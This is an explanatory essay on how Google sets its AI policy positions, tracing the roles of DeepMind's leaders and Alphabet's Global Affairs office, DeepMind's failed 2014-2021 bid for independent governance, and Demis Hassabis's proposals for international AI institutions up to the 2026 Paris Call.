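# Who sets Google's AI policy positions: DeepMind's leadership or Alphabet's Global Affairs office

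## Who speaks for Google on AI policy

Like the few other companies that build the most capable AI systems, Google tries to influence the laws that will govern them. It answers government consultations, publishes proposals, lobbies legislators and sends executives to international summits. Two parts of the company, Google DeepMind and Global Affairs, do most of this work. Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Brain research team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Global Affairs handles government relations, regulation and legal matters for Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

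DeepMind's leaders and Alphabet's Global Affairs office have often sounded different on AI policy. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, told the Guardian that AI needed international oversight, which could begin with a body like the UN's climate panel. In March 2025 Google responded to a White House request for comments on AI policy by asking, among other things, for federal rules that would override a patchwork of state laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A few weeks later Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, told Axios that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis uses to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, would be "a very powerful technology, and it can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025).

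These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can want an international body to oversee AGI and still object to fifty sets of state rules. But an official who hears both has good reason to ask which one Google would act on and who inside the company decides.

### The offices and the people who run them

Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Kent Walker is president of Global Affairs for both. According to *Kent Walker*, a short biography on Google's blog, Walker joined in 2006 and oversees the company's engagement with governments around the world. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which featured Walker as an event speaker, has a fuller biography that lists Walker's teams as content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance. Walker, a former federal prosecutor, has also led Google's advocacy on competition,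 copyright and privacy. The office that speaks to governments about AI therefore also speaks to them about Google's other policy concerns, and it has to weigh its position on AI against those.

Google DeepMind has had two leaders since August 2026. In the memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, then the lab's chief technology officer, would run it as senior vice president and report to Pichai. The Information played down the change, reporting that Kavukcuoglu had already been managing the lab day to day while Hassabis was its public face.

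For policy, the wording of the memos matters more than the job titles. Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, but did not list policy. Hassabis gave up operational duties but expected to keep working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", and Pichai said the new role would involve actively shaping the future of AGI, which gives Hassabis a broad mandate to speak. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned any authority over the people who write Google's filings or over the laboratory's own policy staff.

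James Manyika belongs to neither office. When Google merged its laboratories in April 2023, he was senior vice president for technology and society. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai had also put him in charge of Google Research, the part of the old research organisation that stayed outside DeepMind. Google Research's subjects included responsible AI. Google therefore had at least one more senior executive with a claim to speak on AI and society.

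The job titles and the August memo imply that Walker's and Kavukcuoglu's reporting lines meet at Pichai, if not lower down. Pichai is therefore the obvious person to settle a disagreement between the two offices, though that doesn't show he has ever had to.

### DeepMind's own policy staff

Both Walker and Google DeepMind deal with governments. DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs is Tom Lue, a lawyer who once advised the White House budget office. Lue held that title by September 2025, when the law firm Mayer Brown invited Lue to a fireside chat (*Leadership in the Law*, 2025). According to Stanford's undated biography, *Tom Lue*, the job covers the laboratory's legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. Before a summit of governments in South Korea, Lue wrote in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) about how such meetings could galvanise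 cooperation on the safety of frontier models.

Owen Larter runs DeepMind's policy side. *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026), a June 2026 podcast episode that touched on how AI companies form policy, gives his title as senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs. *Mr Owen Larter*, a biography from the British conference foundation Ditchley, credits him with leading the laboratory's work to shape regulation in the United States, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere. This plainly overlaps with Walker's biography, which also describes a person in charge of talking to governments about regulation. Larter also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. DeepMind's policy staff have also included Séb Krier, who writes about AGI policy under his own name.

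A separate Frontier Strategy and Governance team does research and, according to a Google DeepMind job advert, briefs "senior leadership on AGI governance priorities". Its members come from fields such as international relations, security and economics as well as technical safety. If a team helps draft Hassabis's proposals for international bodies, it is probably this one, but that is a guess based on its remit.

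Larter presumably reports to Lue, because Lue oversees public policy. Google's memos and the biographies of Lue and Larter do not show whether Lue reports to the head of the laboratory, to Walker, or to both, as lawyers and lobbyists in a large company's business units sometimes do. Lue's title fits any of the three, since it includes the name of Walker's division and places the job at DeepMind. The most detailed outside account, *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025), is a chart for subscribers to The Information of the 24 people who ran the laboratory, which by then had 5,600 employees. It dates from September 2025, before the leadership changes.

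*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Global Affairs in early September. The transfer makes sense only if Walker did not already run the team. Lue's lawyers and policy staff may also have been outside Walker's control, or they may have had a reporting line to him all along.

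Google's job adverts are more informative about who does the writing. In May 2026, Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026) advertised for a London policy specialist whose duties included drafting briefing material, "speech content, and policy narratives" for the laboratory's executives and travelling with them as counsel. Another advert sought a public affairs lead to write core messages, blogs and policy papers about DeepMind's work. A fuller copy of that advert, Google's *Frontier Public Affairs Lead, DeepMind*, places the post in the Global Communications & Public Affairs team. The name suggests a company-wide department rather than a DeepMind unit. If so, people managed elsewhere in Google write some of the text that goes out under DeepMind's name.

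The adverts also show that staff prepare Hassabis's speeches as well as filings, so a speech may be partly the institution's work too. The views are his own and he has held them for years, but several people may have shaped how he presents them to a minister.

### The councils

Google has set up several internal councils on AI, with similar names and different powers.

Walker oversaw the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then became chair of the AI Responsibility Council, according to the GASA biography. The AI Principles are the company's published commitments on how it develops and uses AI, and until 2025 they ruled out work on weapons. Global Affairs was therefore involved in Google's rules for its own AI from the start, well before a safety team was moved there. For some years it also housed the people who applied those rules. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*,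 OODA Loop's digest of press reporting from early 2024, places the Responsible Innovation team, then Google's main internal ethics reviewer, in the division's office of compliance and integrity. The team had just lost its leader and was facing a restructuring.

It is uncertain whether the AI Responsibility Council still meets. In February 2026, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) named other governance forums but not this one. The council very probably existed, because Walker's speaker biography says he "became chair", and such biographies usually come from the speaker's own office. But that wording doesn't make clear whether he still holds the post.

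DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is much better documented in Google's own material. In an April 2025 report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, Google (2025) called it "Google DeepMind's governance body". The council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of a new model's capabilities, gives guidance during development, and later reviews further test results. Its decisions "inform releases". In a December 2025 post on its work with Britain's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) described the council as active. Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* lists the chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. The page predates the 2026 reorganisation, which may have changed both the chairs and the council's place in the company.

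Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, an advisory body. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the council analyses the risks of AGI, recommends safety measures and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. None of the 2026 Google documents cited above confirms that the AGI Safety Council still exists.

The *Progress Report* names two further bodies. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind "approves model releases", a stronger verb than Google used for either of the laboratory's councils. An AGI Futures Council, with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors, offers recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Google listed "alignment on national and international standards" among the council's topics, which is the closest any of these bodies comes to policy toward governments. The published duties of the rest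 concern models, research and products. None of these bodies has a stated power to approve a filing or a position on a bill.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind also publishes rules for itself in the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model comes close to having them. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The version that Google described to the OECD had one set of levels for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, and another for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

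Staff run "early warning evaluations" on a model at intervals, giving it tools and other aids so that the results also reflect what people could soon build with it. Each level has a lower alert threshold, which should flag any model that might reach the level before the next round of tests. The laboratory then chooses how to respond. To prevent misuse, it can tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), train the model further to refuse, or filter and monitor what users do. To guard against deception by the model, it may use automated monitoring of the model itself.

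By February 2026 Google had added a level for harmful manipulation of users. It had published a report on how Gemini 3 performed against the framework and why the company judged the model safe to release. The company had also brought in outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute.

### How far a statement binds the company

A signed contract is better evidence of what Google wants than a remark in an interview. The evidence below is ordered from the weakest commitment to the strongest, based on whose name is on the statement and how much Google would lose by acting against it.

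| Kind of statement | In whose name | Cost of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The researchers | Almost none |
| Executive's essay or interview | The executive | Awkward questions for that person |
| Filing to a government | The company or the laboratory | Officials can quote it back, though it answers one set of questions at one date |
| White paper | The company | Google has to abandon a proposal that it chose to make |
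| Endorsement of a bill | The company | Legislators who relied on it lose an ally over a text that everyone can read |
| Contract | The company | The other party can go to court |

Parts of this ranking are debatable. Filings and white papers rank close together, and a filing in which Google asks for one specific change to a law may commit it more than a white paper full of general principles. The name on the cover can also complicate the ranking. Before the first AI safety summit, in 2023, the British technology secretary asked for an account of safety practices, and Google DeepMind replied in its own name with *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). A government could fairly take the reply as a statement by Google, which owns the laboratory, but would have found it harder to hold Google's lobbyists in Washington to it.

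Research papers are the least authoritative statements of Google's position, even when they deal with policy. Axios described DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety as a starting point for conversation rather than a set of instructions.

The AI Principles and the Frontier Safety Framework do not fit the scale well. Unlike most policy statements, they govern conduct, and staff can appeal to them in an argument. But Google wrote both and can change them, as it has already done with each. They are a stronger commitment to outsiders than a statement in an interview, but a much weaker one than a contract.

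### Authorship, approval and override

Asking who decides Google's position combines three questions: who writes it, who must approve it before release, and who can block or reverse it. Each may have a different answer. For example, a policy specialist at DeepMind might draft a paper that Walker's lawyers must clear and that Pichai could withdraw. DeepMind would then have written Google's position but not set it.

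Google has published part of its process for releasing a model, in which the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews and the Launch Review forum approves. It has published no such procedure for policy positions, and most of the drafting stays inside the company, so the remaining evidence is indirect and varies in quality. A signature shows who takes responsibility for a text, but often someone else wrote it. A job advert describes what Google wants an employee to do, but doesn't show that anyone did it on a given occasion. Leaks can be better evidence. The Wall Street Journal's report on the transfer of the responsibility team, for example, drew on an internal email and message-board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. But leaks tend to come from people who are unhappy with a decision.

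Override is the hardest of the three to observe. If Global Affairs had blocked a DeepMind proposal before publication, or the other way round, outsiders could not tell this from agreement. The absence of a public reversal therefore proves very little, although a reversal would prove that somebody had the power to make it. Claims about who approved or could have blocked a Google position are mostly inferences from titles, reporting lines and timing, and deserve less confidence than claims about whose name was on the document.

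## DeepMind's attempt to win independent governance, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind and Google disagreed for about seven years over who should own DeepMind's inventions and control their use, above all any AGI it might build. Google's final refusal to grant DeepMind independent governance became public, so this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can see who overruled whom. The dispute was not about what Google should tell governments, but a DeepMind with its own board and charter could also have lobbied and answered consultations without Google's consent. The outcome therefore affects how much DeepMind's leaders can promise ministers.

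Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, gave the fullest account of the negotiations in the business magazine Colossus. Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a digest of a podcast interview, reports that Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and that Hassabis could veto direct quotes but not the use of the information in them. Mallaby's account is therefore unusually well informed about Hassabis's side, and may lean towards it. Reuters (2025) supports the outline. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told the news agency that he and his co-founders had tried to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference, and that he worked for several years to spin it off or at least to let it operate independently.

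### The ethics board

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer in 2014. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, that the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund research by designing games. According to Mallaby, it needed more money for computing and staff than it could comfortably raise, and Hassabis was tired of fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google, and Elon Musk also tried to buy the company. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, after Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms.

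One of those terms was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that senior London barristers drew it up and that both companies signed it in the year before the acquisition. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. It also put any core AGI technology DeepMind developed under a panel called the Ethics Board. Another source said all three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the panel, whose membership was secret. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said ethics oversight had been a priority from the beginning.

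If this description is right, Google accepted a narrow veto in 2014. The veto covered AGI, which nobody had yet built, and somebody would have had to decide when a system qualified. It gave DeepMind no say over Google's ordinary products or lobbying.

The ethics board met only once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis had invited Musk onto the board to avoid hard feelings over the sale, according to *Book Review*, millicosm's critical essay on Mallaby's biography. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended. According to a passage from the biography quoted in *Book review*, a separate LessWrong post, Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. By the end of the year, Musk had co-founded OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers.

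OpenAI's arrival also undermined the reasoning behind the board. Hassabis had hoped for what AI researchers call a singleton, a single laboratory that would develop AGI on behalf of humanity and make sure it was safe before releasing it. A board that controlled such a laboratory's technology would in effect have controlled AGI. Once a second well-funded laboratory existed, the board could restrain only one competitor in a race. Showing DeepMind's plans to outsiders had also become risky, because people who knew enough to judge them might be able to copy them.

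Hodson's account is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's. Four years after the SpaceX meeting, Hodson still had a source who described the Ethics Board as solid legal backing for DeepMind's control of its most dangerous technology. Perhaps the contract remained in force after the board stopped meeting, or the Ethics Board was a smaller body than the group that met at SpaceX. Either way, there is no public record of the board ever making a decision, and a right that only a dormant panel can exercise is of little use to DeepMind in a dispute with the company that funds it.

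### The spin-out talks

DeepMind's next plan, a spin-out, was more ambitious. According to Mallaby, its founders discussed the plan in 2016 with Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then chief executive of Alphabet, and the talks got as far as a term sheet. A term sheet lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contracts, and most of it is usually not binding.

A spin-out would have given DeepMind broader power than the ethics board. The board's veto applied to one future technology, whereas the directors of a separate company can choose its chief executive, approve its contracts and decide who may use anything it makes. How much of this power DeepMind gained would have depended on how many board seats Google kept and who funded the research. A separate company would also have needed its own lawyers and policy staff, and could have signed its own filings. Of the arrangements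 the founders sought, a spin-out would have done the most to let DeepMind take its own positions on regulation.

Page was about as sympathetic a negotiator as the founders could have hoped for. Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and recounted that early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer, visited DeepMind in November 2016, but no spin-out followed. Drummond oversaw the legal affairs that now belong to Walker's division. The founders saw control of AGI as a question of safety, but for Google it was also a question of corporate law and property, so a deal would have needed its lawyers as well as Page.

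The balance of power inside the company then shifted against DeepMind's leaders. The LessWrong *Book review* describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who was already running Google. Pichai focused on the nearer term, and Google's founders, who were more interested in the long-run future of AI, were no longer active enough to offset this. In December 2019 Pichai also replaced Page as chief executive of Alphabet, so DeepMind now had to ask him for its independence, even though his products stood to gain most from its research.

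DeepMind was also losing a great deal of money while it sought independence. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, according to Hodson. By 2019 its annual loss had reached £477 million. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google or another very rich backer to cover such losses, and Google's claim to own the results grew stronger with every year it paid.

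### What happened to DeepMind Health

During these years Google absorbed DeepMind Health, which DeepMind's founders had said would stay separate. Suleyman set up the unit in 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. The work needed confidential records from Britain's National Health Service. To reassure the public, Suleyman wrote that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services, and appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from health care and technology.

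The announcement that DeepMind Health would move into Google came in November 2018, five days after news of a new Google Health division. Hodson cited documents from freedom of information requests showing that the partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that running Streams as a Google service did not mean Google could use patient data in other products. That may have been true, but Suleyman's assurance depended on DeepMind remaining separate, which he could not guarantee.

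The review panel could not guarantee it either. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when asked to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, the outside board members who supervise a company's managers. DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members had something more radical than directors' powers, because they had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company in public. Huppert had a point, since publicity can restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but it did not stop the transfer.

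If the account of Bracken's request is correct, DeepMind's support for oversight may have been inconsistent. Suleyman was the most eager of the laboratory's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to the LessWrong *Book review*. Yet he apparently would not give the outsiders who reviewed DeepMind Health the kind of formal power that the founders wanted over Google.

### The end of the talks

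Google gave its final refusal in April 2021. A month later, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended years of negotiations with DeepMind's senior managers. The newspaper also covered the story in a podcast, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. According to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, one structure under discussion was the legal form of a nonprofit, which the founders had suggested because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build.

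The proposal to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee went further in one respect than an ordinary spin-out, in which Google could have kept shares and collected profits. A company limited by guarantee, a form British nonprofits often take, has members instead of shareholders and normally distributes no profit. DeepMind's directors would have answered to its charter and its members, and Google might have had no stake to sell and no votes to cast as an owner.

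Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense given how much money it had put into the laboratory. This commercial reason for refusing is the only one that has become public in any detail. It was a reasonable position for an owner. Google had paid $600 million for DeepMind and then covered its losses, and Alphabet's directors would have struggled to explain to shareholders why they were giving up control. Independence from Google would not have made DeepMind accountable to the public either. Under the 2014 agreement, the founders themselves reportedly sat on a panel whose members' names were secret. A nonprofit might have been more open than that, but nonprofit status alone would not have required it to give outsiders any say.

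Olson also reported that a different ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. The change reversed the direction of oversight from 2014, when the founders had negotiated a panel that could stop Google from acting alone. DeepMind's spokesperson told The Verge that the two companies had naturally explored different structures over the years, and that the laboratory had both "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy usually means freedom to choose projects and hire staff, and does not include the right to refuse an owner's demands.

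### Trust in place of structure

According to Mallaby, Hassabis has since come to believe that trust inside the company matters more than governance structures. His own experience gives him grounds for this. The ethics board was a formal structure with eminent outside members, but it met only once, and a rival was created afterwards. A veto is also useful mainly in a crisis, while an executive whom colleagues trust can influence hundreds of smaller decisions before one comes. Events at OpenAI offer some support too, since its nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days because staff and investors took his side.

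The obvious objection to relying on trust is that DeepMind cannot enforce it. If Google uses a model in a way DeepMind's leaders oppose, they can argue, complain publicly or resign, but they have no known contract to take to court and no board of their own to convene. A contract would not have made DeepMind safe from an owner that controlled its budget, but Google would have had to break or renegotiate a written promise, which would have been slower and more visible than an internal decision.

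Trust also depends on particular people staying in their posts. Page has left, and Suleyman moved to Google in 2019 and later to Microsoft. Hassabis gave up daily control of the laboratory in August 2026. His argument also calls for caution because he adopted it after failing to get the governance structures. He may be right, but he would have had an incentive to argue much the same thing even if he were wrong.

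According to millicosm, the attempt to secure oversight was "a complete failure" because no oversight committee survives and Google has absorbed DeepMind and now sells military technology to the US government. This is a fair verdict on formal power, since none of the structures the founders sought is known to be in operation and DeepMind has no known veto over how Google uses its technology. Google's military work later tested the trust that Hassabis preferred to rely on.

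Hassabis's remaining informal influence is harder to judge, because it would not appear in contracts or organisation charts. In 2019 Hodson identified two sources of it. Many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which had reason to fear losing them to a competitor, and DeepMind's scientific successes brought Google good publicity at a time when it had little. Both gave Pichai a reason to keep Hassabis content. As of 2019 Google had interfered little with DeepMind's central research, but it took over the health division at short notice. Google's positions on legislation affect its search, advertising and cloud businesses as well as its AI research, so Hassabis probably had less influence over those positions than over what his own scientists studied.

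## Calls for international AI institutions, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind's leaders never won a separate legal structure for their laboratory, but from 2023 Hassabis and several DeepMind researchers called for international bodies to cover the whole industry. These bodies would assess advanced AI, do safety research or check on the companies that build it. Most of the proposals depended on extensive government action and required very little of Google until that happened.

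### The IPCC, CERN and the IAEA

Hassabis gave his Guardian interview in October 2023, as Britain prepared to host the first summit on AI safety. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported his suggestion that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the longer extract that OODA Loop published, Hassabis said he wanted to follow this scientific panel with "a Cern for AI safety", and then perhaps "one day" an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "which actually audits these things".

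The IPCC assesses other people's research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by DeepMind researchers and outside experts, reports that one recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key documents line by line with the scientists, but can only make changes that fit the underlying report. The panel tries to inform policy without prescribing it. An AI equivalent could tell governments how much a model would help someone build a bioweapon, but could not stop a company from releasing the model.

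CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research itself. European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of equipment that none could afford alone. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, explains that each member state has one vote on CERN's council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. CERN has concentrated on fundamental science and has not set technical standards. A CERN for AI safety would presumably buy computing power, hire researchers and look for ways to make AI systems more reliable.

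The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. An AI counterpart might inspect large data centres or audit the most capable models.

Hassabis's sequence starts with the body that would require the least from Google. An IPCC for AI would take up some of Google scientists' time, whereas a CERN would need access to models that Google treats as trade secrets, and an IAEA would send inspectors. There is a good argument for this order, because inspectors need standards to apply and governments are unlikely to agree on standards while they disagree about the danger. But the order leaves any real constraint on Google to the last stage, which Hassabis hedged with "maybe". Climate policy is a discouraging precedent for starting with a scientific panel, and Hassabis warned that the world could not afford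 the same delay with AI. He also said that none of the analogies was "directly applicable", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023).

Governments have since taken something like the first step. By September 2026 the UN had an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Many people besides Hassabis had asked for such a panel, so its creation is weak evidence of his influence.

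### The July 2023 paper

Ho and colleagues discussed the same three precedents in July 2023, three months before the Guardian interview. They listed the jobs that international bodies might do, from supporting research to controlling the computing power and data that go into AI, and grouped these jobs into four possible institutions. Three of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. The others included Bengio, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Robert Trager of Oxford University.

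| Proposed body | Job | Precedents | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | IPCC | Little existing research on the risks; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | Slow standard-setting; states that will not join; difficulty deciding which systems to cover |
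| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Access alone may do little for poor countries; dangerous technology could spread |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN; the fusion project ITER | Companies may withhold their models; researchers may leave the laboratories where they are most useful |

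The Governance Organization would matter most to a company like Google because its standards could become legal duties. Its monitoring could be light, with states reporting on their own compliance as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the FATF go further and check whether countries have adopted good rules. The paper also mentioned inspections of large data centres, partly on the IAEA's model, but described agreement as likely to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. In a high-stakes treaty, states would worry that their rivals were cheating and that inspectors might expose their secrets. However, training an advanced model takes so much computing power that large projects may be fairly easy to detect.

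Ho and colleagues also considered how to get states to join. Members could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. They could also restrict AI imports from countries without the organisation's certificate, much as states turn away flights from places that ICAO has not certified. These ideas depend on a few governments being willing to use their control over technology. Ho and colleagues noted that a small number of countries dominate cloud computing and chip supply.

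The AI Safety Project would depend more on the companies. Outside researchers can develop some tests with ordinary online access to a model, but to study its inner workings they need the weights, which a laboratory has strong commercial reasons to protect. Chatham House similarly thought that a CERN for AI would probably not control the most capable systems, and would rely on what companies chose to tell it unless the law required more. Google DeepMind and other laboratories had promised selected researchers access, but Chatham House doubted that such promises would mean much without regulation. Google later let Britain's AI Security Institute test its models, acting on part of this agenda without a treaty.

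The paper is a weak guide to Google's position, partly because its authors recommended little. They thought a scientific commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could reach consensus. They said the case for a Governance Organization depended on whether AI posed global risks that technical defences could not handle, and they did not claim that their four institutions were the best way to divide the work.

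Ho and colleagues did not state that the DeepMind authors were speaking only for themselves. Companies often add such a statement to their employees' policy papers, so its absence could suggest that DeepMind was content for readers to associate it with the ideas, but this is weak evidence. The authors also included academics and an OpenAI employee, so nobody could reasonably have taken the text for a Google policy paper. Some readers still credited it to DeepMind. Policymakers could read on the OECD's AI website, in a summary titled *DeepMind*, that "DeepMind explores models and functions of international institutions". The only disclaimer there covered the OECD. An official who read only the summary could easily have concluded that DeepMind was proposing four new international bodies.

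### Hassabis's changing conditions

In February 2025 Hassabis attended the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration and US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Hassabis told Axios that AI rules had to be international because nations would otherwise compete, and that the rules would work only if most nations agreed to them. He was pessimistic about reaching such agreement, and cited climate change as evidence that countries were cooperating less. He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to take part, but Axios noted that he had no specific plan for international cooperation.

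At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing larger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered, according to the extract from Robert Wright's newsletter in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

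Hassabis also described a more ambitious CERN than the safety research body he had proposed in 2023. The world's best scientists would collaborate there on the final steps to AGI, with advice from philosophers, social scientists and economists. It resembles the single laboratory Hassabis had hoped for in DeepMind's early years, except that it would be international. It would take over what may be the most valuable part of Google's AI research. It is not known whether Pichai or Alphabet's board would ever agree to that, and they had no need to decide as long as the plan depended on worldwide cooperation.

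Wright argued that supporting a conditional pause was easy because nobody expected all the other companies to join one soon. This is fair, but conditional promises can still be useful. If several companies publicly make the same promise, governments learn that the companies are held back by fear of one another rather than by opposition to a pause, and can try to negotiate one. This works only if the others know what would meet the condition. Hassabis's answer didn't specify what the minimum standards would contain, who would verify them or how many countries would be enough. Google could have specified these details on its own.

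By June 2026 Hassabis was proposing an institution that would need far fewer countries to take part. France invited executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies to a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Hassabis called there for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". He published a fuller plan the following month.

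This was a considerable change from January, when he had argued that even an agreement among Western countries would be no use without the rest of the world. The June proposal gave no role to China, which has several of the strongest AI companies. The two positions are compatible if he saw the American body as a first step toward worldwide standards, since a pause requires every major competitor to take part, while shared testing methods do not. Ho and colleagues had written that starting with a small group of like-minded countries allows faster decisions but may make it harder to bring in others later. The group might also leave out states whose companies are at the frontier, which they thought it particularly important to cover.

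American politics favoured the smaller proposal. At a meeting of the UN Security Council in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The US government would probably have considered joining only a body under American leadership. Such a body was also the most likely to suit a large American company, so Hassabis's realism was consistent with Google's interests.

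The executives at Évian wanted common standards partly to avoid a different set of rules in each country. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) compares this with the companies' complaints about conflicting state laws in the United States. It accepts the concern as legitimate but argues that standards confined to technical questions would only appear to provide accountability. It proposes giving governments and civil society a place in the process and making the results enforceable, on the model of the FATF, whose standards countries ignore at the risk of being blacklisted in financial markets. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, but the article does more than repeat their case.

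The comparison with the FATF supports part of Hassabis's approach, because the G7 set up the FATF and many states outside the G7 later adopted its standards. But the FATF's blacklisting works because countries need access to international finance. An AI standards body would need some comparable pressure, such as control over chips or cloud computing, which only governments could supply. In the remarks Brookings quotes from the lunch, Hassabis did not discuss enforcement.

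### The Paris Call

Governments outside the United States began making their own demands in September 2026, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The next day, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation on standards and evaluation. Reuters reported that executives from three companies briefed the council. The third company was Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Google was not among the three, but that alone does not show whether it was invited.

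On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

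The developers who signed promised to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to support testing by qualified independent evaluators where this was "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Together with governments and researchers, they agreed to develop common evaluation methods, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. The declaration set no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

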